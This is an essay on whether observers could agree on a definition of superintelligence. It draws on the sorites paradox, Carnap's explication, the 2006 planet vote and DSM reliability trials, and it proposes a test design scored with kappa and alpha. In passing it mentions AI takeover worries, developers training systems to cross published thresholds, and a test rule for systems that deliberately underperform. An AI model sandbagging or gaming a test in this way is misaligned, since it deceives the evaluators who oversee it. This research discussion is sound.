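Suppose 1,001 systems are numbered from 0 to 1,000 by how many of 1,000 tasks each does far better than the best human experts. System 0 is plainly not superintelligent, and system 1,000 plainly is. It seems absurd that beating the experts on one more task could make an ordinary system superintelligent. But if one task never makes the difference, then system 1 is not superintelligent because system 0 is not, system 2 is not because system 1 is not, and so on, until system 1,000 is not superintelligent either. Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because the ancient version was about a heap of sand.

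An observer who must answer "yes" or "no" for every system has to switch from "no" to "yes" somewhere in the series. Suppose Ann first says "yes" at system 900 and Ben at system 960. They disagree about the 60 systems from 900 to 959 and agree about the other 941, or 94% of the series. Observers can therefore agree on the clear cases even when the border is vague.

However, developers who keep improving their systems will eventually build one that falls in the disputed range. If each new generation wins 20 more tasks and a generation lasts four months, Ann and Ben will disagree about the newest system for a year, which is long enough for a lawsuit.

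A third verdict, "cannot yet say", would help them. Suppose Ann says "no" up to system 880 and "yes" from 970, while Ben says "no" up to 900 and "yes" from 985. They still disagree about which systems are borderline, but neither says "yes" where the other says "no". This would be enough for a scientific report, though a judge or an arbitrator usually has to say "yes" or "no".

Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. If they are right, either Ann or Ben is mistaken about the systems between 900 and 959, but they cannot find out which one.

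The series also simplifies the problem by varying only the number of wins. One system might narrowly beat the experts on 99% of tasks, while another beats them by an enormous margin on 90%. Ann may consider the first closer to superintelligence and Ben the second. They would then disagree about how to order the systems as well as where to put the cut-off, and a vote on the cut-off would not settle the order.

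### Seventy definitions and no unit

Observers could at least rank systems by intelligence if it were a single quantity, but published definitions describe different things. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 of them from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", and Roger Schank as "getting better over time". A finished model that no longer learns could be highly intelligent by Minsky's definition and not intelligent at all by Schank's.

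Brock remarks that no two of the definitions quite agreed. Legg and Hutter thought this was too pessimistic, because many of the definitions, "suitably interpreted", mean the same thing in different words. They noticed that most concern an agent in an environment, its success at some goal, and its ability to adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", the idea behind their score. They do identify a common theme, but only a very generous interpretation would make Minsky and Schank agree about the finished model.

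Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, argues instead that the definitions concern three different kinds of intelligence. "Immediate" intelligence is acting rationally here and now. "Cumulative" intelligence adds lifelong learning, and "full-spectrum" intelligence adds many other capacities, including language, self-awareness, feelings and collaboration. On this account, a system could far exceed people in immediate intelligence and fall well short of them in cumulative intelligence.

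Brock's main objection, taken from Michell, is that being able to rank intelligence from less to more does not make it a quantity. Amounts of a quantity must also add together, as two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. An IQ score shows only how far someone is from the average of a reference group. The scale has no true zero, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. Yet Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which makes sense only if equal steps on the scale of intelligence are equal amounts of it.

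In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who were good at one kind of mental test were usually good at the rest, and inferred that the tests draw on a common underlying ability. This pattern is the best evidence that intelligence is a single quantity. But Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, repeat the standard criticism that many different causes could produce the same pattern of scores. The pattern is also weaker evidence about machines. A child who could prove a new theorem could certainly count the mugs in a photograph, but the best models sometimes miscount them.

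The philosopher Tim Crane also rejects the idea of a scale of intelligence. The interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026) presents his view that arguments about intelligence hide other arguments people should be having.

All of this could be true without ruling out a definition of superintelligence. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, the winner does not depend on how the organisers convert times and distances into points. In the same way, testers could require

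$$a_i \geq h_i + L_i \quad \text{for every task } i$$

where $a_i$ is the system's result on a task, $h_i$ is the best human result, and $L_i$ is the lead that testers require, in whatever unit suits that task. The unit might be minutes saved, errors avoided or Elo points. Nobody has to add one task to another or assume that intelligence is a quantity. Brock's objection is therefore decisive against a definition like Chalmers', which subtracts one being's intelligence from another's, but it does not touch this one.

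When a system loses on some tasks, whether it counts as superintelligent again depends on how testers divide the work into tasks and weight them, which they can settle only by convention.

### Values and interests

Choosing a convention involves values. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Excluding physical tasks, as *Levels of AGI* does, treats mental work as more important, and counting only economically valuable work ranks other work below it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, extend the point to "superintelligence" and argue that people disagree about such terms because they want different things for society. They cite Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as a concept that falsely appears neutral. This seems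 fair, since its score favours tasks that a short program can simulate, and no observation shows that those tasks matter most.

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is more suspicious of motives and calls warnings from people who are also building the technology "politics masked as predictions". He argues that talk of superintelligence makes AI companies look like humanity's reluctant guardians and distracts from present harms, such as software that dictates a warehouse worker's every movement. There is some evidence that companies choose the word for commercial reasons. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk replaced "AI" with "superintelligence" on earnings calls in autumn 2026. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that, with labels like Microsoft's "Humanist Superintelligence", the choice between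 "AGI" and "superintelligence" now depends partly on one product's roadmap.

O'Sullivan's account does not fit everyone who uses the word, because Sanders and MIRI have no AI to sell. More importantly, people can still apply a definition that values and interests have shaped. The legal blood alcohol limit for driving is 0.05% in Utah and 0.08% in Nevada. To choose these limits, legislators had to weigh safety against freedom, and bar owners had a stake in the result. A driver at 0.06% is over the limit in Utah and under it in Nevada, but in either state two police officers with working instruments will reach the same verdict.

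The parties' interests are a greater threat to lasting agreement, since a party that expects to lose from a verdict will try to change the definition first. Anyone who wants a definition to last therefore has to consider who can revise it.

### Replacing a word instead of analysing it

Someone can accept much of the sceptic's case and still use explication, a method developed by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Explication means replacing a loose concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose, without claiming to have found out what the old word really meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four standards for the replacement. It should be exact, similar enough to the old concept to do the same job, fruitful for further work and, if several candidates do equally well on the rest, simple. When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they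 accepted a concept of fish that was less similar to the old one because it was more fruitful.

Carnap's own work on the word "confirm" shows how this can end a dispute. Scientists say that evidence $E$ confirms a hypothesis $H$, which could mean either of two things:

$$P(H \mid E) > t \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(H \mid E) > P(H)$$

"Confirms" has two senses, and neither is the correct one. In the first, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable than some threshold $t$. In the second, it only has to make the hypothesis more probable than it was before. If a medical test raises the probability of a disease from 1% to 10%, it confirms the disease in the second sense but not in the first, unless $t$ is below 10%. Hempel had shown that a few plausible-sounding assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Some of those assumptions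 were about the first sense and some about the second, so the absurd result disappeared once Carnap separated the two.

By these standards, "beats every human at chess" is an exact and simple replacement for "superintelligent", but its meaning is not similar. The definition by Genewein and colleagues is much closer to the original meaning, but too inexact to settle hard cases. Carnap's method allows several replacements for one word, so observers can use different definitions for different purposes, as long as they agree on one for the decision at hand.

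The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept only serves "to change the subject" and leaves the philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many such problems come from loose wording and disappear once the wording is fixed. Strawson's objection is stronger for "superintelligence" than it was for "confirm", because someone who fears losing control to a superior mind will not feel safer if the word is redefined as a benchmark score. Requiring the new concept to be similar to the old one offers some protection, but people have to judge for themselves how much similarity is enough.

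### What the vote on "planet" settled

In August 2006, after telescopes had found several more bodies like Pluto, astronomers tried to settle the meaning of "planet" by convention. On 16 August the International Astronomical Union published a draft definition that would have given the solar system 12 planets, including Pluto and Ceres, the largest asteroid (IAU, 2006). Eight days later its members adopted a different definition, which left eight planets. A planet now had to orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have "cleared the neighbourhood" of its orbit, which Pluto has not done.

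The result depended on how IAU members voted rather than on any new discovery about Pluto. According to the IAU, the resolution on objects of Pluto's kind passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions, while another, on calling them "plutonian objects", failed by 183 to 186. A resolution that would have kept dwarf planets as a type of planet got only 91 votes.

Twenty years after the vote, textbooks still list eight planets. Many geologists who study planets dislike the official definition and use others, based on a body's own physical properties, that count Pluto as a planet. But they do not dispute that Pluto fails the official one. As with Gallie's effective champions, the vote produced a reliable public verdict without ending the argument about which definition is best.

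A vote on superintelligence would probably work less well. "Cleared" is a vague word, but the IAU's members could leave its exact boundary open because no known body in the solar system was near it. The astronomer Steven Soter calculated that each of the eight planets has thousands of times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone, while Pluto and Ceres each have less mass than the other objects in their zones combined. AI developers, however, release better systems every few months, so some system will probably land close to any boundary. They can also train a system to cross a published threshold. No organisation has the authority over AI terms that the IAU has over the names of planets.

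### How the purpose changes the threshold

Brun (2016) distinguishes improving a concept for use in a theory from making it more exact for purely practical reasons. Most legal definitions of superintelligence have practical aims, so the consequences of misapplying them matter.

Suppose an official gives a probability $p$ that a system has the abilities a definition is meant to catch. Let $A$ be the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of missing a system that does have them. The expected cost of acting is $(1-p)A$ and the expected cost of not acting is $pM$, so the official should act when

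$$p \geq \frac{A}{A+M}$$

If a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be in a safety inspection, the official should act once the probability reaches 1%. For a contract where each side would lose the same amount from a mistake, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly sending an engineer to prison is ten times as bad as wrongly letting one go, the threshold is 91%.

Two observers can therefore disagree about a system and still agree on what to do. If one puts the probability at 5% and the other at 40%, both would order the inspection and neither would pay out on the contract. They would choose differently only if the threshold lay between their estimates, such as at 10%.

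MIRI's deliberately low limits on training compute make sense as a precaution, but they would be absurd in a contract that transfers billions of dollars when superintelligence arrives, because a model of ordinary ability could trigger the payment. Even a precaution can produce too many false alarms, since each one does some harm and legislators may repeal the rule after enough of them.

### Dividing the word or dropping it

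If one word covers several ideas, the obvious remedy is to use several words, for example by dividing superintelligence by breadth. *AI as IA* (2025) distinguishes general superintelligence from the "domain-specific" kind, which includes the chess computer Deep Blue and the game-playing program AlphaZero. Observers could agree on such cases immediately, and could probably agree that system X is superhuman at 600 particular tasks. But the narrow label leaves out breadth, the reason Good and Bostrom expected superintelligence to transform the world.

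Superintelligence can also be divided by degree. In January 2026 a writer worried about AI takeover proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that vastly outthinks humanity as a whole. People had begun to use plain "superintelligence" for systems that were very good at some coding tasks, and the writer chose a clumsy name partly because people are less likely to borrow one. Observers would easily agree that X does not qualify, since the largest organisations beat it on 95% of tasks.

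Some readers of the proposal saw no reason to give up a word whose established meaning was clear enough. Others pointed out that whether an AI can overwhelm humanity also depends on humanity's defences, and that a less intelligent system might do so by surprise, so "takeover-capable AI" would name the danger more directly. But that term, like the British bill's definition, would be hard to test for safely. The narrower definition also excludes large numbers of moderately superhuman systems that slowly gain influence, which worried the proposer too.

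Rosenbloom's method would keep the word but no longer use it to classify systems as superintelligent or not. It defines a disputed concept by a core that everyone accepts as necessary and a map of the points still in dispute. For superintelligence, the core might be "better than humans at cognitive tasks", and the map would show how much better, at how many tasks and than which humans. Observers could then agree that X beats the median adult on 98% of tasks, the best experts on 60% and the largest organisations on 5%. This keeps nearly all the information, but a court could not use it to convict anyone, because a conviction would require a yes-or-no answer on whether X is superintelligent.

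The most radical proposal is to drop the general term and name specific abilities instead. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) criticises the popular warning that superintelligent machines could treat people as people treat gorillas. Brock argues that anyone who wants to support this warning has to identify what the machine can do and how that gives it power over people who resist. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues likewise want researchers to pursue many "highly specific" goals instead of AGI. They concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the problems they describe, but they doubt it would be enough, because the word is so closely tied to hype. If the field insists on an overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, though observers would hardly find that easier to judge.

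Listing specific abilities in the definition makes agreement much easier. Two observers can check whether a system found an unknown flaw in an operating system and wrote a working attack, without deciding whether that is intelligence. But a list covers only the abilities its writers thought of, so it may miss a new one, or a dangerous combination of abilities that look harmless one at a time. Legislators could add a clause for "any comparable capability", but observers would then have to agree on what is comparable.

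## How agreement could be measured, and a test designed to produce it

Several observers can test a definition of superintelligence by applying it separately and comparing their verdicts. The simplest comparison is to count how often the verdicts match, but this overstates agreement because two observers who were only guessing would also match some of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky matches. It uses the share of cases on which two observers agree, $p_o$, and the share on which they would agree by chance, $p_e$, given how often each of them says "yes":

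$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose that two observers judge 50 borderline systems. Both say "yes" to 20 and "no" to another 20. They split over the other ten, with each observer alone saying "yes" to five. They therefore agree on 40 of the 50, so $p_o$ is 0.8. Each says "yes" half the time, so $p_e$ is 0.5:

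$$\kappa = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.6$$

In this example, kappa also equals the gap between two percentages. The second observer says "yes" in 20 of the 25 cases (80%) where the first says "yes", and in 5 of the 25 cases (20%) where the first says "no", a gap of 60 percentage points.

Now suppose that the two observers judge 100 systems, most of them plainly too weak. Both say "no" to 96, and each says "yes" to two that the other rejects. They agree 96% of the time, which sounds excellent. But each says "no" to 98% of the systems, so chance alone would make them agree on 96.08%:

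$$\kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx -0.02$$

The two observers never said "yes" to the same system, so nothing suggests that they would recognise the same superintelligence. When one verdict is so rare, a few answers can also change kappa a lot. If both observers had said "yes" to two of the 96 systems, they would still have agreed on 96% of the total, but kappa would have been 0.48. If neither had said "yes" to anything, kappa would be undefined, because its formula would divide zero by zero.

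Almost any two people would agree that a spam filter or a chatbot from 2020 is not superintelligent, whatever definition they use. Agreement about such systems, even hundreds of them, therefore proves little about a definition. A useful study needs borderline systems, or descriptions of them if none exist yet.

A study's designers can also raise kappa by adding easy cases. If they add 25 obviously superintelligent systems and 25 obviously weak ones to the first example, and the observers agree on all of them, kappa rises from 0.6 to 0.8 even though the observers are no better at judging the hard cases. Readers therefore need to know the mix of cases to interpret a published kappa.

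Cohen's kappa requires exactly two observers who both judge every case. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of observers, each of whom may judge only some of the cases. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that "yes" against "no" counts for more than "yes" against "undetermined". The formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement that the observers showed and $D_e$ is the average that chance would produce. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

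### What happened when psychiatrists tried it

Psychiatry provides the best-documented attempt to produce agreement with operational definitions. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers found, about fifty years ago, that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones. The American Psychiatric Association responded in 1980 with the third edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-III, which replaced general descriptions with explicit criteria. The text on the disorders grew from 38 pages to 295, according to *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America* (Andreasen, 2006). In trials of the new criteria, psychiatrists reached an overall kappa of 0.72.

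The trials for the fifth edition, DSM-5, measured agreement more precisely. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) reports that 279 clinicians at 11 centres interviewed 2,246 patients. More than 86% of the patients had a second interview with a different clinician between four hours and two weeks later. The trial's organisers chose both clinicians at random, and neither knew the other's diagnosis. The clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way and then filled in a computerised checklist of the criteria.

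Rare disorders caused the same difficulty as the 100 weak systems. Clarke and colleagues calculate that if 5% of patients have a disorder, a reasonably precise kappa (a standard error below 0.1) requires 28 patients with the disorder, and so a sample of 560. They reduced the number by recruiting extra patients who seemed likely to have the rarer disorders, then weighting the results to match each clinic's usual mix of patients. If one AI system in 20 were a serious candidate for superintelligence, a study of randomly chosen systems would likewise need 560, probably more than there are frontier models to test.

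Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) reported the results in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*. The table shows some of the adult diagnoses, with labels the organisers had fixed in advance.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% interval | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (including dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | Very good |
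| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.66 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 | Unacceptable |

At the Houston site, such kappas meant that when the first clinician diagnosed a patient with PTSD, the second did too about 82% of the time, compared with 13% when the first had not. For depression, the figures were about 52% and 27%.

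Regier and colleagues blame much of the disagreement over depression on patients who have several disorders at once. One clinician may diagnose depression, anxiety, alcohol problems and PTSD, while another thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. Observers of AI could disagree the same way if one counts a failure only as poor memory and another also counts it as poor planning.

Agreement also varied by site. Kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston, although clinicians at both sites used the same criteria. A definition of superintelligence that two teams in one laboratory apply consistently might therefore produce much less agreement elsewhere.

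Agreement between clinicians, as measured by kappa, has fallen a long way since DSM-III. Boberg and colleagues report kappas for schizophrenia of 0.57 in 1974, 0.81 in the DSM-III trials and 0.46 in the DSM-5 trials. The methods also changed, so the drop does not prove that the criteria became worse. For a third of the DSM-III patients, both clinicians judged the same interview. In the DSM-5 trials, each clinician interviewed the patient separately, and a patient may give different answers on different days. The DSM-5 trials also included patients with unclear symptoms, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

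Standardising the interview seems to improve agreement, though not enough to settle every diagnosis. Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, combined 46 studies in which interviewers followed a fixed structure. The pooled kappa was 0.69 overall, but it ranged by diagnosis from 0.55 for psychoses unrelated to mood disorders to 0.81 for opioid use disorders. The patients differed from those in the DSM-5 trials, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that a definition needs rules for gathering evidence as well as criteria for judging it.

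Psychiatrists have also disagreed about how much agreement is enough. In Psychiatric News (2012), David Kupfer, who led the work on DSM-5, praised the "good to very good reliability of most diagnoses". By the trials' own labels, 14 of the 23 results were good or very good. But "good" began at a kappa of 0.40, and in the 1970s the leading researchers had called only values above 0.7 satisfactory. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter sent before the results came out, cited a study of children's skin lesions that had described kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor".

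### The price of reliability

*What kind of science for psychiatry?* (Kirmayer and Crafa, 2014) describes a more serious and growing concern that psychiatry's reliability was "bought at the price of validity". Regier and colleagues themselves point out that doctors can agree perfectly about who has a fever, even though patients with fevers have many different diseases. Kirmayer and Crafa also criticise the "pseudo-precision" of criteria that require a specific number of symptoms or a specific duration on the basis of limited studies. Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!* reported that in 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, called reliability the DSM's strength and lack of validity its weakness, and announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories.

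Andreasen quotes a warning in DSM-III that most of its criteria rested on clinical judgement and had not been fully validated. The criteria were meant as a minimum for making a diagnosis, but students memorised them as if they were a complete account of each illness. In Andreasen's view, DSM gave researchers a common vocabulary, "but probably the wrong one".

Reliability still matters, despite this complaint. If clinicians cannot agree on who has a disorder, researchers who study patients with that disorder are not all studying the same group. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, therefore calls reliability the first test of validity. But reliable diagnoses still need further tests, such as whether patients with the same diagnosis have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatment or share a laboratory finding. Kirmayer and Crafa report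 that researchers found no laboratory test specific enough for clinical use, and that many drugs worked across several diagnoses.

A cut-off such as "95% of task families" could easily become pseudo-precise in the same way. Observers might all calculate the percentage correctly and, after a few years, forget that somebody had simply chosen 95.

### A study nobody seems to have done

A search of one large preprint archive found no study that measures how well observers agree when they apply a definition of AGI or superintelligence to the same systems. The search was limited, so such a study may exist elsewhere. Aguilera Briones comes closest, with rules for rating the definitions themselves. Independent raters have not yet tried these rules.

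Such a study would not have to wait for a superintelligent system, because researchers could use written cases, as Boberg and colleagues did in psychiatry. They recruited 1,038 doctors in 19 countries and gave most of them two of nine case descriptions, chosen at random. For each case, the doctors picked one diagnosis from a list of 30. Nobody rated all the cases, so Boberg and colleagues used alpha instead of kappa. Two doctors agreed on the same case about 55% of the time, and chance would have produced 13%:

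$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1 - 0.549}{1 - 0.131} \approx 0.48$$

Agreement varied widely between the cases. For one, 94% of the doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. For another, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia, the survey's preferred answer. Experience made no significant difference to agreement. The doctors were not told to work through the official criteria, so the survey measures how they usually diagnose. Careful use of the criteria might have produced more agreement.

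For superintelligence, researchers could write 60 result sheets for imaginary systems, most of them borderline, and recruit 100 observers. They would randomly assign each observer 12 sheets and one of two definitions to judge them by. That would give 20 verdicts per sheet, about ten under each definition. If one definition produced a clearly higher alpha than the other on the same sheets, that would be good evidence that the wording of the higher-scoring definition helps observers agree. Researchers could use the sheets on which observers split most evenly to find which words to revise.

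Observers would probably agree more on paper than in practice, because those given identical sheets cannot disagree about how to run a system or whether a result is genuine. Boberg and colleagues regard their figure as an upper limit for a similar reason. A definition that fails on paper is therefore unlikely to succeed in a laboratory, but one that passes still needs to be tested there.

### Building the test

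The designers of a real test should first write down what the verdict is for. Aguilera Briones distinguishes between settling public claims, giving people a shared vocabulary, forecasting, and triggering precautions. These purposes need different tests. If everyone knows that this test is meant to settle public claims that a system is superintelligent, that should prevent disagreements that arise because one observer is trying to prevent a disaster while another is trying to avoid an unfair ruling.

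Next, the designers fix the meaning of the definition before anyone runs a system. They might choose:

- a battery of 20 task families with 50 tasks each;
- a comparison class of five leading specialists per family, with the system facing whichever of them has the best average;
- a margin of at least 10 points on a 100-point scale;
- coverage of at least 19 families out of 20, with the level of a typical adult in the last.

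They also have to specify the conditions. *The Relativity of AGI* lists education, culture and access to tools among the things that make "human" an unclear standard, so the rules must describe how the specialists trained and which software they may use. The rules must also set the system's computing budget and deadline and name the memory aids it may use, since these aids made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Other designers could defend different numbers, but fixing them in advance removes most disagreements about what the words mean.

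The tasks should be new to every system. An outside body could write them, keep them secret, use each set once and publish it afterwards. Observers would then have much less reason to argue about whether a system had memorised the answers. Publishing the used tasks would also let outsiders find mistakes in the answer key.

At least two teams not paid by the developer should then run the system separately. Each team rates its own records before seeing the other's verdicts, then rates the other team's records to show where any disagreement comes from. If the teams reach different verdicts on the same records, they are judging differently. If they agree on each set of records but the two sets lead to different verdicts, the system performed differently in the two runs, or one team handled it better. This design keeps the two comparisons apart because the DSM-III trials mixed shared and separate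 interviews, which makes their kappa harder to interpret.

Teams also need a third verdict, "undetermined", and shared rules for using it. Suppose a system's lead varies from task to task with a spread of 25 points. Over 50 tasks, the average lead then has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. If the required lead is 10 points, a team says "yes" to a family when the average lead is at least about 17 and "no" when it is below about 3. It says "undetermined" when the lead falls in between, when the work has no agreed check, or when there is evidence that the system deliberately did badly. This prevents disagreements that arise only because teams guess differently in unclear cases.

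Without such rules, two cautious teams could agree completely by answering "undetermined" every time. Kappa doesn't count this as agreement beyond chance, because teams answering this way would agree just as often by chance.

Before giving an overall verdict, the report should state whom the system faced, how large its lead was in each family, and how many families it won. Readers who prefer another comparison class or lower coverage can then work out their own verdict from the same results. They will still disagree about the label, but they can see which choice they disagree on. Aguilera Briones similarly refuses to combine ratings into one score because a single number hides what people disagree about.

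The teams should publish their agreement with its uncertainty, which most people underestimate. In the example with 50 borderline systems, a kappa of 0.6 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.82, which runs from "questionable" to "excellent" by the DSM-5 labels. The teams should also decide in advance how much agreement is enough, which would prevent an argument like the one psychiatrists had over the word "good". By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha below 0.67 is poor and 0.80 or more is acceptable.

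Finally, every change to the test needs a version number and a stated reason, and should apply only to later runs. Aguilera Briones considers the change from the first ARC-AGI test to the second well documented and publicly justified, but marks the definition down for stability because scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Running a few of the same systems on both versions would show how the scores relate. Observers who cite different versions could then at least tell that they are not contradicting each other.

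### System X under the test

System X, the imaginary system that beat the best individual experts on 600 of 1,000 tasks, can illustrate such a report. The original testers recorded only who won, so two teams have to run X again and measure how far it leads the experts. Suppose the teams divide the 1,000 tasks into 20 families of 50 and reach the following invented verdicts on whether X beats the best specialist by the required margin.

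| | Team B: yes | Team B: no | Team B: undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A: yes** | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Team A: no** | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| **Team A: undetermined** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The teams agree on 16 families out of 20, so $p_o$ is 0.8. Each says "yes" nine times, "no" seven times and "undetermined" four times, so chance would produce agreement on 36.5% of the families:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.8 - 0.365}{1 - 0.365} \approx 0.69$$

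With only 20 families, the 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.96, so the teams cannot tell from this one system whether their agreement is mediocre or nearly perfect.

Despite disagreeing over individual families, both teams conclude that X is not superintelligent by this test. Each counts nine families as won by X and four as undetermined. Even if X won all four, its total would be 13, well short of the required 19.

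Two of the four disagreements arose because the teams' runs gave different results. In image interpretation, Team A measured a 5-point lead, which counts as undetermined, and Team B measured a 2-point lead, which counts as a "no". In software, Team A measured a 16-point lead and Team B a 19-point lead, so only Team B could answer "yes". When the teams exchange records, they agree about all of these results, and using more tasks would probably bring the results of the two runs closer together.

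The other two disagreements remain after the exchange. Team A says "yes" to experimental science because X's predictions matched the laboratory results, while Team B wants another laboratory to repeat the experiments first. For written advice, Team A accepts the reviewers' average score and says "no", but Team B thinks the reviewers disagreed too much for the average to be meaningful. The designers could settle both with a clearer rule in the next version. Both teams say "undetermined" for strategy and the design of institutions. These two families have no agreed check, so clearer rules for counting wins would not help.

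The level of agreement also depends on how the teams calculate it. None of the four disagreements is between "yes" and "no". If the teams count every mismatch equally, alpha is 0.69, which is tentative by Krippendorff's convention. If they place "no", "undetermined" and "yes" at 0, 1 and 2 and square the distances, so that a mismatch between "yes" and "no" would count four times as much as one between adjacent ratings, alpha is 0.88, which is acceptable. Either method is reasonable, but the teams have to choose one before they see the ratings.

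The disagreements would matter for a better system. Suppose both teams judge that a successor to X wins 17 families. In an eighteenth, Team A measures a lead of 18 points and says "yes", while Team B measures 16 and says "undetermined". The two families without an agreed check stay undetermined. Neither team can confirm or rule out 19 wins, so both report an undetermined overall verdict. The teams agree, but the developer and the regulators still don't know whether the system meets the definition.

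The designers might respond by dropping the two unchecked families from the next version. Reaching 95% coverage then requires all 18 remaining families, because 17 out of 18 is only 94%. On the same results, Team A now says the successor is superintelligent and Team B says it cannot tell. Using 200 tasks in the disputed family instead of 50 would settle this dispute, because the margin of error would halve and a lead of either 16 or 18 points would be enough for a "yes".

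A critic might accept every rating but object that the new version no longer includes strategy or the design of institutions, which may matter more to the critic than the other 18 families together. Adding tasks would not answer this objection. The designers could borrow the psychiatrists' approach to validity and name in advance some outcomes, outside the battery, that a superintelligent system ought to produce. For example, they might predict that systems that pass will solve problems that large research organisations have failed to solve, and that systems that narrowly fail will rarely do so. If the two groups did equally well, the battery would be measuring the wrong thing, however high the teams' alpha was.
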